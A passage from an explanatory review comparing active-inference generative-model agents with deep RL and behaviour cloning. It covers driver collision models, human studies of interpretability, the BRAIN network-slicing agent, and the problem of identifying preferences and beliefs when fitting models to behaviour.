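| Accumulation of surprise | responses far too fast; no collisions with the car that never stopped, but many at the shallow angle |
| Random variation in predictions | no collisions with the oncoming or the turning car |
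| Looming, or only its threshold | braking too early behind distant cars; little change elsewhere |
| Time to move the foot | braking about 0.2 s earlier |
| Expectation that others obey the rules | fewer collisions at the medium angle, more at the shallow angle, almost none at the intersection |
| Information gain | almost no change |

Several of these changes made the model safer. That is a drawback here because the aim is to predict when people crash, though it would be welcome in an agent built to drive. Some of the added safety also depends on what the other car does. A driver who assumes that an oncoming car will hold its course can swerve early and escape, but may hit the car if it turns back.

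Information gain mattered as little here as in most of the Gameworld games. Schumann and colleagues had expected this, because a driver in an emergency can do little to learn what the other car will do next. They report that information gain does affect the model's behaviour when the view is limited. They acknowledge that without it, the model resembles a standard engineering controller that plans from uncertain beliefs. The model predicts people's behaviour mostly because of the specific psychology in its generative model, and another planning framework could probably use the same psychological components.

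Two parameters need careful tuning. Small changes to the collision cost made the fit much worse, and moderate changes to λ could shift response times by seconds. Most of the others could vary without much effect on the results, which makes the model easier to tune but means these scenarios provide little evidence about the true values of those parameters in people.

The revised paper includes a short comparison with ADAPT, a neural network that learns from recorded traffic to predict the paths of road users. ADAPT is a supervised model, not a deep RL agent. Schumann and colleagues ran it on the oncoming-car scenario and found that it did not capture human behaviour well, probably because its training data contained few emergencies and its training objective was too simple.

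This supports the researchers' case for building knowledge of emergencies into a model by hand, but they tested only one network on one scenario, and they had tuned their own model on that scenario. The intersection, on which they had not tuned it, would have been a fairer test. They also note that networks of this kind run much faster, because the networks don't have to search through plans, and predict routine driving with increasing accuracy.

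## Has anyone shown that people understand generative-model agents better?

Wei and colleagues repaired their crashing driver model by reading its parameters, and Heins and colleagues fixed AXIOM the same way after a colour change. Both groups had built the models they were reading, so their repairs don't show that a safety inspector would read the same parameters correctly, or would do better with them than with a neural network and good tools for analysing it.

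Researchers can test how well people understand an agent by giving them tasks that require that understanding. Four such tasks are useful, and the two-lever agent can serve as an example for each.

| Task | What a person would do with the two-lever agent |
|---|---|
| Predict the next action | say which lever the agent will pull after an unrewarded pull |
| Find the cause of a fault | work out that the agent keeps pulling a dead lever because B rules out a switch |
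| Repair the fault | change B, and leave the preference c alone |
| Trust it to the right degree | follow the agent when its model fits the levers, and overrule it when the model doesn't |

Someone may do well on one test of understanding and badly on another, and researchers haven't agreed on which should count. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) write in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that there is no consensus on how to define or measure interpretability, and Wei and colleagues also say in their driving study that there is no established metric. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that interpretability should be judged by what people manage to do with a model, not by how clear it looks to its designers. Asking people whether they like an explanation can't replace testing whether it helps them, since Hase and Bansal, cited by Sado and colleagues,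 found that the explanations people considered good were not the same as the ones that helped them.

### A proposal for agents that explain themselves

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, argue that generative-model agents are explainable by design, and that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem". They reason that the factors in an explicit generative model have labels, so a person can read each factor's contribution from the model's structure. Anyone with the model can also look up the agent's beliefs and see how they change. All seven researchers were at VERSES, the company that later made AXIOM.

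But people can have access to a model's beliefs without understanding them. Wei and colleagues had full access to their driver model's beliefs, yet they still had to plot sample observations to learn what its states meant. Albarracin and colleagues partly allow for this by describing the person who can audit such a system as "fluent in the operation of such models", which few drivers or hospital patients would be.

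For everyone else, they propose adding a three-level hierarchy and an interface. In the hierarchy, the lowest level chooses actions, the middle level treats the lowest level's beliefs as data and controls attention, and the top level tracks where that attention is directed. The interface, possibly a large language model, turns the agent's beliefs and reasons into ordinary sentences.

The interface would reintroduce some of the original problem, because it relies on a language model, which Albarracin and colleagues themselves call a black box. Suppose the two-lever agent switches levers because its belief has changed, but the language model's explanation is that the agent now has a stronger preference for reward. That explanation sounds reasonable but is wrong, and only someone who can read the agent's beliefs and preferences would notice.

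Their paper contains no experiments with a working agent or with people. As a proof of concept, it cites a simulated agent from 2019 that could report its own emotional states. It leaves methods for auditing such systems to future research.

### An agent that manages a mobile network

Basaran, Maier and Dressler (2026), in *BRAIN*, built an active inference agent that displays its beliefs while it works. The agent, also called BRAIN, divides the radio capacity of a mobile network cell among three services, or "slices". One carries high-speed data such as video, one carries traffic that can't tolerate delay, and one serves small devices such as sensors. A shorter paper by the same researchers, also titled *BRAIN*, reports fewer tests.

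The tests used a real 5G cell with two user devices, a physical modem and a software one. Every few tens of milliseconds, BRAIN receives each slice's data rate, queue length and number of data blocks delivered. It uses these to update its belief about whether demand on each slice is low, medium or high. It then scores the available actions and takes the one with the lowest expected free energy. Each action sets the slices' shares of the bandwidth and the rules for scheduling their traffic. BRAIN prefers a high data rate on the first slice, a short queue on the second and reliable delivery on the third.

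BRAIN gives operators two displays. A heat map shows the probability it assigns to each level of demand over time, and a chart splits the expected free energy of the chosen action into a preference cost and an information gain. In one example, BRAIN assigned a high probability to high demand for high-speed data, became uncertain when demand fell, and then settled on medium demand. Arrows on the heat map mark actions it took to gather information, after which it again assigned a high probability to high demand. An operator could use the displays to tell whether BRAIN had cut a slice's bandwidth because it inferred that demand was low or in order to gather information.

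To interpret the chart, though, the operator would need to know which formula BRAIN uses, and the papers disagree with themselves about this. The algorithm in both papers is

G(action) = risk − information gain.

This formula takes risk from one standard form of the score and information gain from the other. Risk already falls when the next observation is harder to predict, so combining them gives the agent an extra bonus for actions with unpredictable results. Another equation in both papers gives information gain the opposite sign, as AXIOM's main formula did, although the surrounding text describes BRAIN as seeking information.

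### BRAIN's results against deep RL

The shorter paper compares BRAIN with three deep RL agents. The best of the three was an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value function together. BRAIN's mean reward was 28.3% higher than the actor-critic agent's. BRAIN came close to its peak within 3,000 training episodes, while the actor-critic agent took about 6,000 to level off.

The longer paper adds two more deep RL agents, a fixed rule tuned by hand, and a sudden surge in traffic. After the surge, all the learning agents met their service targets less often, but BRAIN's rate fell the least and recovered fastest.

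These results favour BRAIN, but the papers overstate or misread some of them. Both abstracts present the 28.3% as greater robustness to changes in traffic, but in the shorter paper's results it is the difference in mean reward. For the slice that serves small devices, the shorter paper's results show that BRAIN delivered a median of about 60 data blocks per second, compared with 70 to 80 for the deep RL agents. The paper concludes that BRAIN reacts faster because its cumulative distribution curve reaches 50% at a lower number of blocks, but this means that BRAIN typically delivered fewer blocks. The longer paper reports a modest advantage for BRAIN in blocks delivered for this slice.

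Both papers also cite BRAIN's lower training loss as an advantage, although the losses of different learning algorithms measure different things. It is also unclear how much training the deep RL agents had. The longer paper gives about 100,000 steps and equates this with several hours, but at its stated 20 milliseconds per step, that many steps take 33 minutes.

No network operator took part in either study. Basaran and colleagues interpreted the displays themselves, knowing how the agent worked and when the traffic had changed. They list interpretability for operators among their results, but in reviewing earlier research they write that active inference's potential for built-in explainability "has yet to be concretely validated", and their experiments do not validate it. They also did not compare the displays with explanations of the deep RL agents, although they describe a tool, SYMBXRL,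 that translates such agents' states and actions into logical statements.

### Explaining a deep RL agent to 124 people

Researchers have tested explanations of deep RL agents on people. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants watched clips of an agent playing Pacman and judged whether saliency maps matched the clips. They also had to explain the agent's moves and predict the next one. They could match the maps to the right scenes, but someone can do that without knowing what the agent will do next.

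Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested understanding more thoroughly in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course and had them watch a deep RL agent play a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends.

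The agent had a separate value network for each of six kinds of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. Its value for an action was the sum of the six predictions:

Q(state, action) = Q₁(state, action) + … + Q₆(state, action).

Anderson and colleagues drew the six predictions as bars. Suppose the agent predicts that attacking the first area will gain 120 points from an enemy fort and lose 30 from damage to friends, while attacking the second will gain 70 and lose 5. The agent attacks the first because its total is 90 points rather than 65, and the bars show the gains and losses behind that choice. This deep RL agent has labelled outputs because its designers named the six kinds of reward before training.

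One group of participants saw the reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. The reward bars made a clear difference on their own (p = 0.01), while the evidence for the saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.09).

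No group, however, got better at predicting the agent over the 14 decisions. At some decisions where the agent acted counterintuitively, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At three others, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. One control participant simply reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, and was right, while people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. They also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) calls the combined explanation "far from a panacea" for this reason.

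The experiment also tested, unintentionally, whether participants could find a fault in the agent. Its reward bars often showed large predicted losses from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never attacked a friend if it had another choice. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit friends, so its value estimates still included losses from future accidents. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that these predictions were too pessimistic. Labelled quantities therefore helped some people find the fault, but most of those who saw the bars, roughly half of the 124 participants, missed it.

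### When visible parameters make mistakes harder to notice

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied how seeing a model's parameters affects people's judgement. They used linear regressions that estimated apartment prices in New York. One used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the model's parameters, and others saw it as a black box. All participants saw the same apartments and, except for one unusual apartment, the same estimates, so only the presentation varied.

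The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Their main test of whether people would catch the model's mistakes was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each of the two extra bathrooms without accounting for the unusual combination, so its estimate was far too high. People who understood how the model priced bathrooms should have noticed this and lowered the price.

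| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of visible parameters on correcting the model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original design | harmful |
| 2 | 750 | prices scaled down to US levels | harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated all prices before seeing the model | no clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

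The small visible model's one clear advantage was that people in the first two experiments could guess its estimates more accurately than those of the other three versions. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to accept its estimates unchanged. The eight-feature model with visible parameters gave the worst results on all three measures: guessing the model's estimate, following it and predicting the real price.

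Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the displayed numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people also had to guess the model's estimate before giving their own. Those who could see the parameters guessed the inflated price more accurately, which may have pulled their own estimates upwards. The results of the warning fit the attention explanation, since people did as well with the visible model as with the hidden one once they were warned that the apartment was strange.

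Reading the parameters did help the researchers themselves find the mistake. They designed the trap by looking at the large number attached to bathrooms and working out where it would make the model's predictions wrong. They had time and knew what they were looking for, as Wei and colleagues did when they traced the crash to their driver model's beliefs. The participants had to judge one apartment after another. An engineer who inspects an agent before its release is in a similar position to the researchers, while an operator who watches BRAIN's heat maps during a shift is closer to the participants.

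The experiments used regression models and members of the public, so they can't show how well engineers would understand an agent. But they suggest a use for a generative model that doesn't require anyone to inspect it continuously. Such a model can calculate how probable each observation is, and an improbable one could trigger a warning like the one in the fourth experiment. A behaviour cloning network that outputs only actions would need a separate detector for unusual observations. The warning would work only if the model gave truly unusual observations a low probability, which engineers would have to check.

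### A comparison of the two kinds of agent

Researchers have run experiments with people and generative-model agents. In 2016, for example, Ning Wang, David Pynadath and Susan Hill studied people working with robots that planned using a POMDP. But the papers on BRAIN, AXIOM and the car-following model report no test of whether outsiders understood the agents. Anderson and colleagues studied only a deep RL agent, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied no agents, so neither study can show which kind people understand better.

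A good test would follow the design of the apartment experiments, which kept the model's behaviour the same and varied what people saw. Researchers could train a network to behave exactly like a generative-model agent, then give one group of people the agent's beliefs and preferences and another group the network with the best available tools, such as probes or reward bars. Both groups would predict actions, trace faults and repair them. Some faults should be in the generative model's assumptions, where a clearly labelled parameter could mislead people who trust it.

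## What does it cost to fit meaningful parameters from data?

To build an agent that behaves like particular people, researchers have to infer those people's preferences and beliefs from their behaviour. A recording of traffic, for example, doesn't contain the gap a driver prefers to keep from other vehicles. Inferring these preferences and beliefs takes computing time, recorded behaviour and expert labour. It can fail even when researchers have plenty of all three, because different preferences and beliefs can produce the same behaviour.

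### Planning inside the fitting loop

Behaviour cloning is simple to fit, because the network goes straight from observations to action probabilities. In a generative-model agent, the parameters affect actions only through beliefs and plans, so the fitting procedure has to compute both. Wei and colleagues fitted their driver model, AIDA, with a nested loop:

1. Propose values for the observation, transition and preference parameters.
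2. Go through each recorded drive and calculate the belief that an agent with those parameters would hold at each moment.
3. Solve the planning problem, which gives the probability of each action under each belief.
4. Score the proposal by adding up the log-probabilities of the accelerations the drivers actually chose.
5. Adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the score, and return to step 2.

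Other fields use the same design. Economists have used a version of it since the 1980s to infer people's preferences from their choices over time, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies the idea to animals, modeling them as acting optimally under assumptions about their world that may be wrong.

To value one action in one state, AIDA's planner averages over the 20 possible next states, which takes 20 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). Doing this for all 20 states and 15 actions takes 20 × 15 × 20 = 6,000 multiply-adds, and repeating it for each of the 30 steps that AIDA can look ahead takes 180,000. A laptop can do that in about a millisecond, but it has to repeat the whole calculation for every new proposal.

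At this size, updating the belief takes about 400 multiply-adds per recorded moment, or 56,000 for a typical 14-second drive. Belief updates therefore take more arithmetic than planning once a parameter update uses four or more drives. The simpler of the two cloning networks has no planner, but it needs roughly 4,000 multiply-adds per moment. AIDA and this network need broadly similar amounts of arithmetic, even when AIDA's small neural network is included.

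AIDA needs little computation because it has few states and a crude planner. A planner that compared every possible sequence of 30 actions would have to score 15³⁰ sequences, or about 2 × 10³⁵. The number of states matters almost as much. If the designers had divided each of the three inputs into 20 levels instead of letting the fit find 20 categories, the model would have 8,000 states, and one planning solution would take 29 billion multiply-adds, 160,000 times as many as with the 20 categories.

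Economists have found ways to avoid solving the planning problem for every proposed set of parameters. One method first estimates from the data how often people choose each action in each state, then treats these frequencies as known. If the reward is a weighted sum of K features, the researcher solves only K + 1 systems of equations, once, at the start. This makes the estimates less precise, because the frequencies are noisy in situations that people rarely encounter. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that reports speed-ups of up to a thousandfold. These shortcuts suit problems in which the researcher can see the state. In a POMDP the relevant state is the agent's belief, which changes with the proposed parameters, so the researcher can't just count how often people chose each action in it.

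Preferences can be fitted on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But the reward function has 360 million parameters, so nobody could read through them all as they could AIDA's 20 preferences.

One run of the loop is rarely enough for any model, because the score can have several peaks and the search may stop at a low one. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) fitted active inference models to each participant's choices separately, running the search repeatedly and keeping the best result. Wei and colleagues found that AIDA's accuracy on new drivers in familiar lanes varied more between random starts than the other models' accuracy did.

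Deep RL needs no recordings of people, but it does need a reward function and a great deal of interaction. Rawat and Rust note that training now usually takes place in simulators, over thousands or millions of iterations, because an agent that is still learning makes bad decisions, which can do real harm when people are part of its environment. This is a problem for modelling drivers, because a realistic traffic simulator has to contain the kind of human-like drivers the researchers were trying to build. AIDA and the cloning networks learn from recordings instead. Their training set held about 880 drives, or roughly 123,000 recorded moments, which is 16 for each of AIDA's parameters. Neighbouring moments are so alike that the effective number is much smaller.

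### Wanting it more or trusting it less

More computing power would not help with a deeper problem, which the two-lever agent shows on a small scale. Suppose a researcher doesn't know how often a participant believes the good lever pays. If r is this believed reliability, and the bad lever pays with probability 1 − r, the choice rule becomes

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (2r − 1) × (2b − 1))),

where c is again the preference for reward and b the belief in the left lever. The first choice depends only on the product of the three factors. With b = 0.8, a participant with c = 2 who believes the good lever pays 90% of the time has a product of 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A participant with c = 4 who believes it pays 70% of the time has 4 × 0.4 × 0.6, which is also 0.96. One cares less about reward and trusts the levers more, yet no number of first choices could tell the two apart.

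Their later choices differ, because the believed reliability also affects how much each learns from a result.

| | c = 2, believed reliability 0.9 | c = 4, believed reliability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| P(left) at first | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Belief in left after an unrewarded left pull | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| P(left) after that pull | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Belief in left after a rewarded left pull | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| P(left) after that pull | 0.82 | 0.78 |

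The participant who thinks the levers are unreliable gives little weight to one failure and will probably try the left lever again. Sequences of choices can therefore separate parameters that single choices cannot, but the amount of data a study needs depends heavily on whether the participants' choices are rewarded. If the researcher uses only the second choice in each game, it takes an average of about 23 games that begin with an unrewarded left pull to make the correct explanation 20 times as probable as the other. It takes more than 700 games that begin with a rewarded left pull.

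Each additional unknown brings back some of the ambiguity. If the researcher doesn't know the initial belief either, a participant with c = 4, a believed reliability of 0.8 and an initial belief of 0.7 also pulls left with probability 0.72 at first and 0.35 after a failure. This participant differs from the first one mainly after a reward, pulling left with probability 0.87 instead of 0.82. Parameters are identifiable when no other setting explains the data equally well. These would be identifiable in principle, but a few dozen choices would be too few to identify them in practice.

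The same problem arises in traffic, where a driver who follows closely may like short gaps or expect them to grow. Wei and colleagues point out that infinitely many parameter settings may fit the driver's accelerations equally well. A wrong setting could attribute close following to a belief that gaps always grow, and a simulated driver with that belief might crash or fail to react at all.

### What perfect knowledge of behaviour leaves open

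Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation is not enough to infer what the person wants. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

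The proof is short, because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. The two-lever agent is a less trivial example. Only the ratio of c to the temperature affects its choices, so c = −2 with a temperature of −1 gives the same probabilities as c = 2 with a temperature of 1, after any sequence of results. The agent with c = −2 dislikes reward but favours the lever it scores as worse, which is the one that gives reward. Researchers never report this explanation because they assume that the temperature is positive, a sensible assumption that doesn't come from the data.

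Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. An absurd one, such as "this person wants to do exactly what they do", contains little else, whereas a realistic one must also specify which actions are mistakes. The agent that wants the opposite and plans backwards is about as simple as the sensible one. This argument is less rigorous than the proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and they can only argue that the result holds in reasonable languages.

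They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about how people plan, which observation can't supply. Fitting a generative-model agent also requires such assumptions, because its designers decide in advance that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose by a softmax over expected free energy. A fitted number counts as a preference only under these assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the true relationship between what people want and what they do is too complex for any simple model to fully capture, so the assumed planner will always be somewhat wrong.

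If researchers assume a planner, they can ask the narrower question of whether the behaviour then determines the rewards and beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, has studied this in problems where the state is visible. The answer is usually no, because there are far more unknowns than behaviour can determine. With 20 states and 15 actions, a complete description of someone's behaviour contains 20 × 14 = 280 independent probabilities, while the person's rewards and believed transitions contain about 6,000 unknown numbers.

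Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of this problem, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that people choose it. This reward function fits the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why people behave that way. It predicts badly once the world changes, because each reward already reflects the consequences the action used to have. If a driver brakes early on icy roads, for example, this function treats braking early as rewarding in itself, and so predicts that the driver will keep doing it in summer.

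Several kinds of extra information narrow the possibilities:

- If researchers assume that people's beliefs about the world are accurate, they can estimate the transitions from data and treat them as known. They then also need the reward of one action in every state, or a formula for the reward with few parameters.
- If researchers know the reward, they can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, who can be assumed to want to win the game, that inferred what servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve.
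- If researchers can watch the same person in different conditions, they can compare. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. Their proof assumes a softmax-like planner, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose problem remains however many environments one observes.

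Experimenters can often arrange such conditions. In the lever task, they could tell participants how reliable the good lever is, which fixes r if the participants believe them. Researchers who work from drone recordings of a highway can't give the drivers such information.

### A prior that ties beliefs to the traffic

Wei and colleagues had to supply the missing information in another way, so they assumed that drivers' expectations about traffic are roughly right. They expressed this as a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings before the fit considers the drivers' actions. The prior favours settings under which the model predicts the recorded observations well, and it is neutral about preferences. The fit then looks for the setting that maximises

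average over drives of Σₜ [log P(actionₜ | beliefₜ) + λ₁ × log P(observationₜ | history)] − λ₂ × Σₛ ‖V(s)‖².

The first term measures how well the model predicts what drivers did, as in the basic loop, and the second measures how well it predicts what they saw next. A model in which gaps always grow could do well on the first term but would do badly on the second whenever a real gap shrank.

The last term is a penalty on V(s), the variances and covariances of the observations in each state. AIDA's expected free energy counts uncertainty about observations as a cost. Without the penalty, the fit could therefore explain why drivers avoid a situation by giving it an enormous variance, when in fact they dislike it for some other reason. (The formula in the paper has a plus sign before this term, which would reward large variances, but the text describes a penalty.)

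The weight λ₁ reflects how accurate the researchers think drivers' beliefs are. At zero, the drivers could believe anything. At very high values, fitting would in effect mean finding the most accurate model of traffic and then using preferences to explain everything else, which is the economists' assumption of accurate beliefs. Wei and colleagues first set λ₂ to 0.1, which was enough to keep the variances reasonable, then tried λ₁ at 0.2, 1 and 4. They chose 1 as the best compromise between predicting the traffic and predicting the drivers. At that value, the log-probability of each observation counts as much as that of each action.

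The prior can bias the fit when people's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the good lever in the lever task gives a reward nine times in ten, but a participant with c = 4 thinks it does so seven times in ten. A high λ₁ would pull the estimate of the believed reliability towards 0.9, and c would fall towards 2 to keep the predicted first choice right. The fit would then understate how much the participant wants reward, and the only sign of this would be poor predictions after a failure, 0.35 instead of 0.60.

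The method extends beyond traffic. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had already estimated rewards and transitions together, and found that this made better use of limited data than estimating them separately. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the accuracy prior to simulated robots. They show that without the prior, the fit both raises the estimated reward of the expert's actions and makes the expert's estimated beliefs about their results more optimistic, and the two explanations can't be separated. The prior relieves this only "to some extent", but it also improved performance. With a high weight on accuracy, the fitted agent plans for bad outcomes wherever the data don't rule them out, and it outperformed leading methods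 that learn from recordings alone.

Wei and colleagues' procedure for AIDA also returns a single best parameter setting. It doesn't show how many other settings would have scored almost as well, so readers can't tell from the fit how strongly the data support the fitted preferences.

### Testing the fit on simulated people

Nobody knows the true preferences of the drivers on that highway. Researchers can still test the fitting method through parameter recovery, in which they simulate participants with known parameters and check whether fitting the model to the simulated behaviour returns those parameters. If the method fails even when the participants match the model exactly, there is no reason to trust its results on real people.

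*Introducing ActiveInference.jl* gives a worked example in which agents move around a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue at the bottom that shows which arm. The researchers simulated ten agents for 300 steps each and tried to recover one parameter, the precision with which each agent chooses its actions. The true values came from a distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 for five of the agents, and from one with a mean of 24 for the other five.

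The paper reports that the fit captured the difference between the groups and that the parameter "recovered fairly well". But its printed estimates for the first three agents are 3.9, 3.0 and 3.4, each with a claimed uncertainty of only about 0.2, and values that low should be rare in either group. The estimate for the tenth is 8.9. The prior also ruled out any value above 20, so the fit could not have recovered the value for a typical member of the second group. The example shows how to use the software, but it is weak evidence that the parameter can be recovered.

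According to the paper, high precisions are hard to recover because behaviour becomes almost deterministic and further increases barely change it. In the lever task, a participant with c = 10 chooses the right-hand lever first about once in 120 games, and one with c = 20 about once in 15,000. In an experiment of ordinary length, the first participant would probably make only one or two such choices and the second none.

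Recovering one parameter is also easier when the rest are held at their true values. Such a test can't reveal a confound between preference and belief, because the fit is given the correct beliefs. A recovery test for the lever task should vary c, the believed reliability and the initial belief together, with the same number of games as the real experiment.

### Fitting many people at once

Psychology experiments often collect too few choices from each participant to estimate several parameters. Hierarchical Bayesian fitting reduces this problem by assuming that the participants come from one population and estimating the population's average and spread together with each person's values. The estimates for people with little data then also draw on the other participants' data.

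Suppose the population has an average c of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one participant's choices alone give an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 1. The hierarchical estimate is 2.4, an average of the two values weighted by precision (one over the squared standard deviation or standard error). With sixteen times as much data, the participant's standard error would fall to 0.25 and the hierarchical estimate would rise to 3.6. This weighting protects against extreme values that are only noise, but it also pulls the estimates for truly unusual people towards the average.

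*Neural Superstatistics for Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Cognitive Models* (2022) notes that hierarchical fitting takes a lot of computation and requires a formula for the probability of the data. The usual algorithms are Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods, which move between parameter settings, visiting each in proportion to its probability. Drawing 4,000 samples for each of 100 participants requires solving the planning problem at least 400,000 times, and normally many more, because the algorithm tries several settings for each sample it keeps. Variational methods are faster, but they assume a shape for the probability distribution over parameters, typically a bell curve. A bell curve would badly misrepresent the distribution for the lever task, where high c with low reliability and low c with high reliability both explain the data well.

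Software has only recently made it convenient to fit active inference models to recorded behaviour. *pymdp* (2022), which presents a Python library for building and simulating agents, describes DEM, an older MATLAB toolbox, as the standard in the field. According to *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, such packages do not usually support fitting to recorded behaviour, and the earlier tutorial by Smith, Friston and Whyte covers only one variational method, in MATLAB. ActiveInference.jl, a Julia library, supports both MCMC and variational fitting. Its developers warn that active inference models need more computation than most models of behaviour, and that fitting large ones to data from many people can be infeasible.

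### Training a network to do the fitting

The loop starts over for each new participant, whereas amortised estimation does most of the computation in advance. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A researcher draws parameter values from a prior, simulates a participant with those values, and repeats this many times. One neural network learns to compress each simulated dataset into a short summary, and another learns to turn the summary into a probability distribution over the parameters. After training, the networks estimate a real participant's parameters almost instantly.

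The method needs only a simulator, so it also works when nobody can calculate the probability of the data under a model. *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation* (Rmus, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives this difficulty as one reason researchers neglect many plausible models. The datasets can be small. *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models* trained a network to estimate, from 27 choices per person, how people trade money now against money later.

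The largest example is CogFormerV2, by Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*. It covers evidence-accumulation models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. The models' parameters include the speed of accumulation and the person's caution. Most amortised networks serve one model, and changing the model usually means training again (*CogFormer*, 2026, which describes an earlier version). CogFormerV2 handles 14.6 billion variants, which differ in which parameters are free and what influences them. Training took about a day on one graphics processor and used 192 million simulated datasets. Huang and colleagues estimate that training a separate network for every variant would take 36.5 billion hours, or about two and a half hours each.

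On 1,000 randomly chosen variants, the normalised error of the estimates was 0.077, where zero is perfect recovery. The network's uncertainty estimates were also close to correct, with its 90% intervals containing the true value about 90% of the time. Because it covers many variants, the network was slightly less accurate than networks trained for a single one.

| Type of task | Error, single-model network | Error, CogFormerV2 |
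|---|---|---|
| Two options (diffusion decision model) | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| Several options (racing diffusion model) | 0.075 | 0.082 |
| Continuous response (circular diffusion model) | 0.043 | 0.049 |

CogFormerV2 did worse on a family of models it had not trained on. After 12.8 million extra simulations, its error on that family was 0.134, compared with 0.076 for dedicated networks. Increasing the number of trials per participant from 200 to 1,000 cut the error by 31 to 40%.

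Faster fitting doesn't solve the identifiability problem. Huang and colleagues found that some parameters, such as how much the speed of accumulation varies from trial to trial, remained hard to recover. In a model of attention, neither CogFormerV2's summaries nor a network built for the purpose could reliably estimate how much people discount the option they aren't looking at. If two parameter settings produce the same behaviour, a network trained on simulations of both can at best indicate that the data don't distinguish them.

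These figures don't transfer directly to active inference. Evidence-accumulation models have few parameters and are quick to simulate, while AIDA has thousands of parameters and has to plan. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) is closer to the nested loop. It trains a network to output the best action for any combination of uncertainties, prior beliefs and costs, then replaces the planner with this network, which makes that step quick and leaves the rest of the fit unchanged.

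When a neural network does the fitting, the result is still a value for c or for a belief, so the fitted agent remains interpretable, but the fitting is harder to check. *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (2026) raises this problem for networks that learn the probability of the data, because their weights have no meaning that a person could inspect. Recovery tests are therefore even more important here, and they are quick to run because a trained network can process thousands of simulated participants in moments.

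### The work that comes before the fit

All of these methods start from a model that somebody has written. In the T-maze example, where the maze has four locations, a researcher has to specify 171 numbers: 72 for how observations depend on the state, 68 for how actions change it, 9 for preferences, 6 for initial beliefs and 16 for habits. Many are zeros and ones, but each is a decision about what the agent knows or wants. The researcher then uses this model to fit a single number to data.

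Schumann and colleagues set 13 parameters of the collision-avoidance model by hand. AIDA needed fewer such decisions because it learned its tables from data, though its designers still chose the inputs, the number of states and the longest horizon. They used a standard statistical criterion, rather than their own judgement, to group the recorded accelerations into 15 actions.

Neural networks need expert labour too. Someone had to work out that a behaviour-cloning network shouldn't see the driver's own speed, and a deep RL agent needs a reward function, which is hard to write for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. But once a team has chosen the inputs and a training method, it can often reuse much of the network on a new task. By contrast, a generative model's tables for a T-maze are of little use on a highway, where a modeller has to decide again what the states are and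 what people might believe about them.

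## Do fitted parameters mean what their names say?

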